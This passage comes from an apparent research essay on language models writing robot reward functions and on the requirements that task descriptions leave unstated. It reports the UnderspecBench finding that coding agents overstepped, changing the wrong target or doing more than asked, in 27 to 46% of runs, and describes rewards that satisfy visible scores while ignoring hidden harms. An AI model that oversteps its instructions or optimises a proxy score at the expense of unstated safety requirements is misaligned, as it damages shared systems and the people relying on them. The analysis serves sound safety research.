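| Fast delivery | Throw, two-handed push, torso push, failure | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
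| Delivery with two-handed contact | Same as the person's | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward for success alone has a coefficient of 0.71 even though it can't distinguish a push from a throw, so a fairly high coefficient can hide a serious omission. The result also depends on the recordings. If none shows a throw, we can't tell from the coefficient that the reward also counts throws as successes. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, and got theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards.

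Unlike the RDA judge, this measure can reflect a requirement that nobody wrote down. Someone who cares about the glassware can rank a hard shove below a gentle one without mentioning glass. This only works if the recordings include both kinds of push and the person notices the difference.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient. Adding a chart of the two rankings brought this to 95%. Because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own success measure, the study shows that the coefficient helps people apply a known preference, but doesn't test whether it captures an unstated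 one.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They tried to match the preferences that one of the researchers had expressed when comparing pairs of landings. Agents trained on the final weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient, and 20% otherwise. Both averages are very uncertain because one group had only six people and the other had five. The work was still slow, and participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

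### Racing without a success score

Some tasks have no ready-made success score. In the Gran Turismo study, the description asked for good sportsmanship, and Ma and colleagues used comparisons between agents instead. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking. A researcher's comments on the winner guided the next round.

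GPT-4.1 couldn't process a whole race, so it received up to three minutes of each agent's first lap in 15-second clips, along with data such as the car's position. It described the two agents' clips side by side, and a language model chose the better agent from the combined descriptions.

Ma and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's choices against those of people who knew the game. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

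| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 78.54% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and driving data | 74.14% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using driving data only | 71.48% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video only | 62.96% |

The people saw only video, which was the least useful input for the model. GPT-4.1 also produced Lee and colleagues' alignment ratings, again from video alone. A thrown package is much easier to spot than poor racing etiquette, so those ratings may be more reliable. Still, the difference between 0.95 and 0.87 is small enough to treat with some caution.

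The researchers compared their full system with two reduced versions, running each ten times. They counted how many final agents stayed within the sportsmanship limits and how many finished ahead of GT Sophy on average.

| System | Within the limits | Ahead of GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model comparisons and human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Human comments, one reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
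| Model comparisons, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have improved sportsmanship more than the automatic comparisons did. A comment can also add something the description left out. Ma and colleagues point out that someone whose standard exists only in their mind may work out what they want only by watching agents drive.

Before training, the system also used GPT-4.1's earlier choices and a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard five of the ten rewards. This probably helped little, because in a later test the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which agents GPT-4.1 would prefer, and each run collected at most 40.

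With enough comparisons, a system can use the coefficient to set reward weights as well as to filter rewards. In a 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward weights to maximise a smooth version of it. They used 118 comparisons to teach an aggressive and a timid driving style in Gran Turismo. The normal reward gave overtaking and the collision penalty a weight of 0.5 each. For the aggressive style, the method raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. For the timid style, it set overtaking to zero and raised the collision penalty to 2.4. The timid agents attempted fewer passes, hit other cars less often and finished further back.

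In these driving experiments, the method adjusted the weights of reward components that someone had already written. It can recover an unstated priority between overtaking and avoiding contact, because the reward measures both. If a person ranks the videos by something that no component measures, the method can only shift weight onto components that happen to correlate with it.

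## Does common sense close the gap or hide it?

A model that judges videos can catch a robot breaking a written requirement, but it has no text to check against if nobody wrote that the robot should avoid damaging the floor. Whether the reward covers an unwritten requirement like this depends largely on what the language model guesses when it writes the reward. A model trained on human writing might guess most of these requirements correctly. But the designer may miss its mistakes about the rest, because a plausible guess can hide the fact that the description left anything open.

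### The argument that common sense closes the gap

The optimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People leave out of a description what they expect a listener to infer.
2. Language models have learned much of what listeners infer, because they trained on text that people wrote for each other.
3. A model can therefore write the unstated requirements into the reward.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity with its own maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists two about quantity, which are to give as much information as is required and to give no more than that. The second maxim explains why someone who wants a box pushed to a target doesn't add that the floor shouldn't be damaged. Under the first, a cooperative speaker who wanted something unusual would mention it, so if the speaker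 doesn't, the listener can assume the usual. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* compares the maxims to contractual obligations, and the assumptions they allow are much like the implied terms in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contracts.

Grice's account covers omissions that the speaker expects the listener to fill in. A designer who never thought about the floor isn't relying on anyone to infer it. Another designer may want the torso at a sensible height but not know what that is in metres. Grice also has a maxim against saying things without adequate evidence, which can conflict with the demand to be informative, so this designer may leave the height out. The model receives the same sentence in all three cases. A sensible default might still serve all of them, which seems right for the floor but less certain for the height.

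Su, Sun and Yu (2026) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper about teams of robots and other agents. They argue that when engineers translate what people mean into numbers, they lose much of it. "Collaborate efficiently", for example, implies little duplicated effort, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handoffs and graceful recovery from failure. A formula with one weight for finished tasks and another for collisions captures little of this. A language model has absorbed common-sense physics, social norms and the structure of ordinary goals, so it can include what an engineer might overlook. The same phrase also applies to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital, whereas an engineer would have to retune the weights.

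The optimists' main evidence is Eureka, whose rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. This is strong evidence that a model can write rewards that train well. But the winning rewards were determined by success scores, which measured at most the stated goal, and only part of it in the kettle task. The unrequested terms in generated rewards, such as smooth driving in the racing rewards and the collision penalty in the drawer reward, are better evidence for the optimists.

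The argument also skips a step, because the policy trains on a formula that the model writes, with weights and variables just like an engineer's. If translating intent into numbers loses content, it can do so whether a model or an engineer does the translating. The claim for generated rewards therefore has to be that the model translates better than an engineer would. This objection has less force for systems in which agents coordinate directly through language, which Su and colleagues also discuss.

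### Four conditions for a requirement to get through

General knowledge in the model is not enough for an unstated requirement to affect the robot. Four more things have to be true of it:

1. Most designers would want it, so the model can guess it without knowing this designer.
2. The model recalls it while writing code, and not only when someone asks about it.
3. The environment has a variable from which the code can compute it.
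4. Its weight is large enough to change what the robot learns.

A requirement fails if any one of these is false. If each were independently true nine times in ten, about 66% of unstated requirements (0.9⁴) would get through. Nine in ten is an invented figure, but it shows how a model that does well at every step could still lose about a third of them.

#### Shared and particular requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Some came from prompts already in use, and GPT-4o suggested others by brainstorming or by analysing the mistakes of smaller models. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each test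 prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten.

The researchers counted an omitted requirement as guessed if a model met it in at least 98% of its outputs. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

| Omitted requirements | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
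| Conditional, such as warning about bad weather | 22.9% |

Format requirements apply almost everywhere, but many safety requirements for robots are conditional. Avoiding a vase matters only when there is one in the way, so the 22.9% for conditional requirements may be a better guide to robot safety requirements than the average. The researchers had also removed requirements that were too specific, so the average already favours widely shared ones. The study didn't test anything like the wishes of one person with a full cup of coffee.

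Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements that people had written down, which fits poorly with Grice's account. If people stated only what the listener couldn't infer, models would seldom guess those requirements. Prompt writers evidently state things a model would do anyway, and they may leave out others because they wrongly believe it will supply them. People have long experience of what other people infer, but few designers know a language model that well.

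#### Knowing a requirement and recalling it

Models can fail to apply safety knowledge that they almost certainly have. In *SPOC*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested language models as planners for a simulated one-armed household robot. Their 25 tasks involved hazards such as running taps, appliances left on and food stored in dirty containers. The instructions either included the safety requirements or described only the task. When GPT-5 mini chose the robot's actions, the robot met the requirements in 24% of tasks if the instructions included them and in none if they didn't. With o4-mini, the figures were 28% and 1.3%.

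Some of those requirements were too specific for anyone to infer from common sense, such as a three-step limit for turning off a tap. Others were ordinary, such as washing a bowl before putting an apple in it. When the requirements weren't stated, two more-structured prompting methods raised GPT-5 mini's result to only 1.3% and 2.7%.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) let agents discover the unstated constraints by exploring a simulated world. Even so, the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. A model writing a reward usually has less information, since it receives the simulator's code but can't explore the simulation.

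These two studies tested agents choosing actions. Evidence from generated rewards comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, who had DeepSeek-V3 write several candidate rewards for the same task. They gave each component an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − (share of the candidates that contain a near match)

Components that appeared in fewer than one candidate in ten (a score above 0.9) were often missing from the human-written rewards. Removing such components from a reward for a robot hand made training worse. The model could therefore produce a useful term but left it out of most of its attempts. These terms helped with the task itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety terms, but a single sample is clearly a poor guide to what a model knows.

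#### Variables and weights

A language model with better common sense still has only the simulator's variables to work with. To reward graceful recovery from failure, the code needs a record of when a robot failed and what it did next, but a warehouse simulator might track only positions and finished tasks. The model can sometimes compute a substitute from other variables, but the substitute, like the speed penalty for the scissors, may favour different behaviour from the original requirement.

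A requirement can also be in the reward and have no effect. In the cup example, a model with excellent common sense might add an acceleration term with a weight of 0.5, and the robot would still rush.

Language models seem to be worse at setting a reward's weights than at choosing its components. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Eureka, a later round performed worse than an earlier one on 23% of one set of benchmark tasks. In 75% of those cases, the model had changed only the weights. On one task, the model kept returning to the same few settings without improving. Their own system has the model choose the components and uses Bayesian optimisation, a numerical search method, to set the weights. With the same number of training runs, it reached an average success rate of 67.5% on a set of two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka.

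That remedy can work against unstated requirements, because the numerical search tunes the weights to the success score. If the language model sensibly adds a smoothness penalty that slows the task down, the search may reduce the penalty's weight to almost zero, much as Eureka's search can drop a torque penalty. A more effective search would do this more reliably.

### The argument that common sense hides the gap

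The sceptical argument starts from the same code:

1. A reward settles every open question, even by omission.
2. Nothing in the finished code distinguishes the designer's decisions from the model's guesses.
3. Designers look for a problem when they see a sign of one, such as an error message, a low success score or disagreement among several samples.
4. A plausible wrong guess may produce none of these signs.

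If these are all true, the designer will discover a wrong guess only by watching the robot, and only if the recordings happen to show it.

An engineer who types 0.5 for a weight knows she made it up, but someone who gets the same line from a model, with a tidy comment beside it, may assume the number was chosen for a reason. In the moonwalk case, the model described the torso height it had chosen as arbitrary only after someone asked. Su and colleagues acknowledge that models can write rewards that sound plausible but are wrong or unsafe, and they call for research on detecting underspecified descriptions.

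Su and colleagues argue elsewhere that language makes objectives easier to review, because people can read "minimize delivery time while avoiding collisions" and approve it. But those people are approving the task description, and the weights and thresholds in the reward could still be unacceptable. One of the experiments Su and colleagues propose would help test this by asking 60 people to predict an agent's behaviour from either the reward code or a description of about two sentences. If a reward departed from its description, people who had read only the description should predict badly.

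### Ten programs that agree

Researchers have tested disagreement among samples more directly than any other warning sign, though in ordinary programming rather than reward design. Several systems generate multiple programs from one description and treat differences in their behaviour as evidence that the description is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested that assumption in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

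They used sets of programming exercises with known correct answers, including 378 short Python problems from MBPP. For each problem they used three damaged descriptions that other researchers had prepared: an ambiguous one, an incomplete one and one that contradicted itself. They sampled ten programs per description by default, and up to 25, and ran them all on the same test inputs. Programs that gave the same output on every input counted as one interpretation. They called it semantic collapse when all the programs for a description shared one interpretation, and called the collapse detrimental if the shared behaviour was wrong.

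Even an original MBPP problem can cause it. One asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer in the tests is the largest whole number.

Underspecification did increase disagreement on average. The researchers measured inconsistency as the chance that two of the programs would differ on a random test input, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose by a factor of 2.79. Yet for most of the damaged descriptions, all ten programs still behaved alike:

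| Description | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |

The average is consistent with the table because a minority of tasks produced all the disagreement. Claude's average inconsistency on the ambiguous descriptions was 15.8%. The 59.8% of tasks with complete agreement added nothing to that figure, so the other 40.2% must have averaged about 39%. A designer would get a clear warning on those tasks and none on the rest.

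The samples also often agreed on a wrong answer. This detrimental collapse occurred in 23% to 55% of the damaged MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of damage, compared with about 10% of the originals. A system that asks the user a question only when samples disagree would not ask one in any of these cases.

#### What agreement can establish

A few samples can all agree even when the model would sometimes read the task differently. If a model would adopt another reading with probability p, the chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, ten samples miss the reading 35% of the time, and the 16 samples in Eureka's first round would miss it 19% of the time. Sixteen matching samples can rule out, with 95% confidence, only readings that the model would adopt more than about 17% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering that threshold to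 1% would take about 300 samples per task.

Even unlimited samples would reveal only which interpretations the model adopts, and other interpretations might fit the description equally well.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless treat agreement among reward components as a sign of reliability, and give fewer training runs to rewards with common components. This seems to save computing time, since their system found better rewards than Eureka with fewer training runs. But agreement would be a poor check on a task description. Their score applies only to components that appear in at least one candidate, so a safety term that every candidate omits has no score.

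### Guesses that change and agents that act on them

A model that correctly guesses a missing requirement may stop doing so when the model is updated or the prompt changes. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama. In 5.9% of cases, a newer version met an unstated requirement at least 20 percentage points less often than the older one did. Drops that large were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. How often a model met a requirement also varied with the wording of the rest of the prompt, more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

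This is less of a problem for an existing reward, because its code stays the same when the model changes. It matters more when someone generates a new reward for the next robot and expects a smoothness penalty because the model included one unasked last time. The task description would be identical, so they couldn't tell from it that the penalty was missing.

Agents that act directly on unclear instructions can do harm sooner. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, which covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches and rolling back releases. Each kind has 32 versions of the instruction, all with the same system and correct action. The versions differ in how clearly they identify the action, how clearly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or a shared system.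 Five combinations of model and agent software ran every instruction without human approval.

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task required. Among runs in which they acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8%. The table shows how often they did the right thing and nothing more when they acted.

| What varied | Clearest or least risky version | Least clear or most risky version |
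|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Consequences of a mistake | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Agents also acted almost as often on shared systems, where the consequences could be serious (64.0% of the time), as in contained areas (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not consistently more as intentions became vaguer or the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a vague intention doesn't. *AM-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that agents are less likely to comply with constraints that are unclear and seldom ask about them.

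If the same tendency applies to rewards, a model might flag that "stay away" doesn't specify from what, but still choose a force limit for a word like "gently" without comment. The agents' behavior also didn't depend on the consequences, which suggests that a model might not add more safety terms just because a real robot will run the policy. DrEureka's clause mentioned the real world, but it also listed specific requirements, so it doesn't show whether mentioning the real world is enough by itself.

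### How far these findings carry over to rewards

None of the studies of missing requirements, collapse or overstepping tested generated rewards, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to rewards. But a single model that repeatedly writes the same wrong program is enough to show that agreement doesn't prove a description is complete, and nothing about reward code would prevent the same thing.

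Wrong interpretations are probably harder to catch in rewards than in programs. The tests in the programming exercises covered all of the intended behaviour, so a wrong interpretation eventually failed one. A robot's success score may measure only a small part of what the designer wants, so a wrong guess about the rest can pass. Comparing interpretations also costs much less for programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that ten Claude samples for each of the 378 problems cost about $13, whereas comparing the behaviour that ten rewards produce means training at least ten policies.

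In other respects the studies may be too pessimistic. In the MBPP experiment, researchers deliberately damaged clear descriptions, rather than leaving out only what a reader would infer. Common sense can't determine which half of a contradiction the writer meant. The damage did less harm in a second set of exercises, HumanEval, where the descriptions still contained worked examples. All ten programs agreed on 76% to 90% of those tasks, mostly on the right answer, and the pass rate for a single program fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

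Small errors can also matter less in a reward than in a program. In the cup example, a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 doesn't change which carry is best. A reward also does no damage until someone trains a policy on it and runs that policy on a robot, so there is more time for review than there was with the agents in UnderspecBench.

A direct study could borrow a method from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026). Annotators read conversations between users and coding agents and judged whether the first instruction covered everything that later proved necessary. If it didn't, they judged whether the later requirements could have been inferred from it. Applying the same two judgements to the comments designers make after watching their robots would give an upper estimate of how much of the gap common sense could close.

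### Objections and replies

#### Stronger models guess better

Stronger models guess more of the unstated requirements, at least in the tests so far. In Yang, Shi and colleagues' study, o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have probably improved on this. More knowledge and better reasoning should help most with recalling requirements that designers share, and may help with choosing weights in sensible units. They help much less when the simulator lacks a variable or when a preference is specific to one designer.

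Better guessing may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sampled 25 times on each damaged MBPP description, its samples agreed with one another on 52.6% to 61.6% of tasks, a higher rate than either of the other models had on any of the three kinds of damage. But Claude wasn't clearly more accurate. On the ambiguous descriptions, at least one of ten programs was correct for 50.7% of tasks with Claude and 51.2% with Qwen. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect disagreement between samples to become a better warning of errors as models improve.

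#### Engineers hide their choices too

A hand-written reward can also contain an arbitrary weight or omit the floor, and few engineers document every choice. Generated code may even be easier to read. This weakens the claim that language models created the problem, and the surveyed practitioners who called their own rewards sub-optimal would probably agree. But an engineer who chose a weight can usually explain how she chose it and what she left out. When a model writes the reward, possibly no one has thought about those choices.

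#### Limit the damage a bad guess can do

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends a reward that keeps the language model's contribution from changing the best policy. The added reward at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step, Φ is a score for each state, and γ is the discount factor. Eureka and Text2Reward use more general rewards without this guarantee, so bad output from the model can change which policy is best.

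The guarantee stops good guesses as well as bad ones from changing the best policy. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 1 point lower whenever the box is scraping the floor. The robot loses a point when the scraping starts and regains it when the scraping stops, so a long scrape doesn't change the total reward. An unstated requirement can count only if the reward is able to change the best policy, and then a mistaken term can change it too. The restricted form is useful for terms that help the robot learn a fully stated goal, but not for filling in parts of the goal that nobody stated.

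#### Ask the model to list its assumptions

Asking the model to list constraints first is the most promising reply, because it makes the model's guesses visible. *LCO* (2026) describes a version for agents. Before the model acts, the system prompts it to analyse the objective as a safety expert and write three to five specific safety constraints, which are then added to the objective. A designer could request such a list before the reward code and delete anything wrong. Even a generic list might remind the designer of the floor.

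The list may still be incomplete, because a model that always interprets "open" as a yes-or-no goal might not identify that as an assumption. No test has established how often models would report such a choice. *AURA* (2026), which tested whether prompting a model to infer the need behind a question improved its answers, gives some reason for caution. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage of the unstated need was 0.804 with this step and 0.733 for an ordinary agent without it. In a further test, the step added 0.163 when the prompt included worked examples but only 0.035 without them, too little to distinguish from chance.

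Adding a long list of assumptions to the prompt can cause a model to miss some of them. In Yang, Shi and colleagues' experiments, models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated one at a time. When it stated 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Newer models may handle long lists better, but if a designer adds every assumption, the model could still miss some of the most important requirements.

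Finally, a list in words can omit the numbers that determine behaviour. "The robot should avoid sudden acceleration" would accurately describe the cup reward both at a weight of 0.5, when the robot rushes, and at a weight of 1, when it doesn't.

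## Ways to supply what the description leaves out

Even with common sense, a language model can't know how much a spilled coffee matters to a particular person. That information has to come from the person, or from what happens when the robot acts. A safety clause can supply it only if the designer already knows what to write. Researchers have tried several other sources, though mostly for tasks other than writing reward code.

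### Asking the question that divides the candidates

Kobalczyk and colleagues treat an unclear task as a set of solutions that all fit the stated requirements. The best question is the one whose answer narrows this set the most. Language models have been trained much more on writing solutions than on asking questions, so the method uses their ability to write solutions to help them ask questions.

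1. The model writes a number of candidate solutions.
2. It also writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the system works out the answer that each candidate solution implies.
4. It scores the questions by how evenly these answers divide the candidates, and puts the best one to the user.
5. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and the next round starts from the longer description.

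The score is the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty from hearing the answer. If every candidate is equally likely, it simplifies to

EIG(q) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of candidates that imply answer k. A yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit, when it splits the candidates in half. Suppose a model has written 16 rewards for the cup task:

| Question for the designer | Rewards implying yes | Rewards implying no | Expected gain (bits) |
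|---|---|---|---|
| Should the cup end up on the table? | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Should the robot slow down near people? | 1 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Would you wait 3 more seconds for the gentler carry? | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The system would ask the third question. The answer shows whether the designer's weight on acceleration is above or below 2/3, without the designer having to think about weights.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. In a ten-round game of guessing an animal, questions chosen by the score led to the right animal sooner than questions the model chose for itself. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model. The method did much worse when it weighted the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities than when it treated them as equally likely, so those probabilities were a poor guide to what the other player had in mind.

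They also tested the method on 48 programming problems, where each question was a test case for the user to confirm or complete. After four answers, the model's programs passed the hidden tests more often when the questions were chosen with the score than without it. A correct program supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer.

Step 3 takes little compute for programs, which the system can run directly, and for questions about a reward's code, such as whether it penalises torque. But to find out whether a reward makes the robot lean, the system has to train a policy on it, so 16 candidates would need 16 training runs.

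The method also works only if the candidates differ. If all 16 rewards ignore the floor, a question about scratches has an expected gain of zero, so a model whose samples all reflect one reading of the task will never ask it. To reduce this problem, Kobalczyk and colleagues prompted for a "diverse, and representative" set of solutions. This raised their measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 with 10 samples, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30. They also leave open how to tell that a task is ambiguous and when to stop asking questions.

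### When agents ask, and whether it helps

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied newer models that could decide whether to ask. They took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two pieces of information from each description, and ran the agents with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model that had the original description played the user. It answered questions about the deleted information and told the agent to use its judgement on anything else.

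The table gives results for two of their three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Full description | Shortened description | Shortened, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
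| | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered more than half, but not all, of the lost performance for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the models hardly asked. How often a model asks seems to depend on the kind of work, since Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its MCP-Atlas runs but only 11% of its coding runs.

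Success also depended heavily on the kind of information that was missing. Without asking questions, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked background context, but on only 36.7% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit. Asking questions raised success on the tasks that lacked a constraint to 77.5% and made no difference on the others. Constraints are much like the thresholds and weights in a reward, which a model often can't infer from common sense.

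In further tests, Pu and colleagues replaced information with vague wording instead of deleting it. A phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas they could sometimes notice the gap left by a deletion. A vague word like "gently" in a task description at least draws a person's attention to the requirement, but it may hide the requirement from an agent by making the description look complete.

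Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help much. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs instead of 186, but its gain in partial credit rose only from 23.3 to 25.6 points. When they told it the user was busy and should rarely be disturbed, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

The simulated user could always supply the missing details because they had once been in the description. A designer who has never thought about torso height couldn't answer a question about it, at least not before seeing the robot run.

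### Demonstrations

A person may be able to show a requirement more easily than state it. In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm has to carry a mug past a laptop and a person. The user gives an instruction, which may be no more than "Stay away", and guides the arm through the task once. GPT-5 receives the instruction, a numerical record of the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It then has to find a clearer instruction that explains why the demonstration departs from the shortest path.

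Some invented distances show how the comparison works:

| Object | Closest approach on the shortest path | Closest approach in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 cm | 35 cm |
| Person | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Table | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The detour added 25 centimetres of clearance from the laptop and hardly any from the person, so "stay away from the laptop" is the best explanation. If the demonstration had also moved well away from the person, GPT-5 could have returned both readings.

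The clearer instruction then affects what the reward can depend on. The reward here is a neural network that learns from demonstrations, not code. GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the instruction, and training adds a penalty for each state s:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, r is the reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. If only the laptop and the gripper matter, changing the person's position shouldn't change the reward, and the penalty grows when it does. The penalty stops the network from learning accidental patterns, such as a preference for curved paths. In simulation, a standard method that uses language without this penalty needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably.

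The researchers tested unclear instructions on six simple preferences, which were to stay near or away from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. A reward trained with both the clarified instructions and the penalty picked the better of two trajectories 21.4% more often than the standard method with unclear instructions. This result is somewhat inflated because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five sets of clarifications.

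They also ran a test on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. They used the learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories, and the gap between its choices and the best available was 44.8% smaller than the standard method's. But this test examined the relevance penalty, not the clarification of vague commands.

A mistake about relevance can create a new omission. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the person's position as irrelevant, the penalty trains the reward to ignore the person. Clarifying the instructions made the marks more precise overall, but GPT-4o then identified 88% of the relevant numbers, down from 91%.

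Demonstrations also give no information about objects that weren't present, and some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. A person can guide a robot arm around a laptop by hand, but would struggle to guide a four-legged robot through a trot.

### Comments on trained behaviour

People can often recognise bad behaviour that they didn't think to rule out. Two systems from 2023 used this ability to revise rewards written by GPT-4. In Text2Reward, one person's comment about which way up a simulated ant should lie supplied a requirement missing from the description. Another comment, about a cube that the robot kept holding, only addressed a training failure.

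In Eureka's version, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic training summary with a person's comments and generated one reward per round instead of 16. The comments used everyday language so that giving them would take no expertise. They published the whole exchange about the humanoid that was supposed to run as fast as possible:

| Round | Main changes to the reward | Person's comment, in summary |
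|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards speed; penalises energy use, joints at their limits and falling | It moves in squat jumps and should run |
| 2 | Rewards alternating legs and an upright torso; penalises having both feet off the ground | It walks like a duck, with its torso very low |
| 3 | Rewards torso height; penalises a low torso | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | Penalises uneven use of the legs and fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso has gone and should come back |
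| 5 | Restores that penalty | None |

Each comment ruled out one odd gait, but the next reward produced another. In round 2, GPT-4 also misread "running" when it penalised having both feet off the ground, which is what distinguishes running from walking. The term for alternating legs was flawed because it rewarded the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn it by holding a fixed pose.

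The fourth comment is about the code, not the robot's behaviour. In that round, GPT-4 had removed the penalty for a low torso and the reward for height. The person noticed that the penalty was missing and GPT-4 restored it, but it never restored the height reward. Someone who only watched videos might have missed both removals, at least until the duck walk returned.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of this humanoid and the best one from the automatic search. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran about a quarter slower (5.58 compared with 7.53). The automatic search scored this task by speed alone, so it would have rejected the reward that most students preferred. This was a small study of one pair of videos, but in the later Gran Turismo experiments, human comments also improved behaviour more than a language model's comments did.

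An existing reward can also supply missing requirements. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the result beat both the original reward and the ordinary search on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at turning them into a reward. They again measured performance by the success score, so the comparison doesn't show whether the search preserved requirements that the score doesn't measure.

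Comments help only with faults that a person can see. A video shows a dragging hip, but it doesn't show a motor running near its torque limit, and a person can't comment on a situation that never comes up in training.

### Rules learned from failure

A monitor can sometimes detect that something went wrong even when nobody has written a rule against it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out the rule from the monitor's warnings. In its system, EPO-Safe, the model plans a series of moves in a small grid world, then learns its score and which steps were dangerous, but not why. After three attempts, it writes up to ten safety rules, which go into the prompt for the next round.

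In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box down traps it permanently in a corner, while pushing it sideways takes two more steps. The agent's visible score counts only the steps and the goal, while a hidden score also counts the damage done by trapping the box.

| Route | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
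| Go round and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

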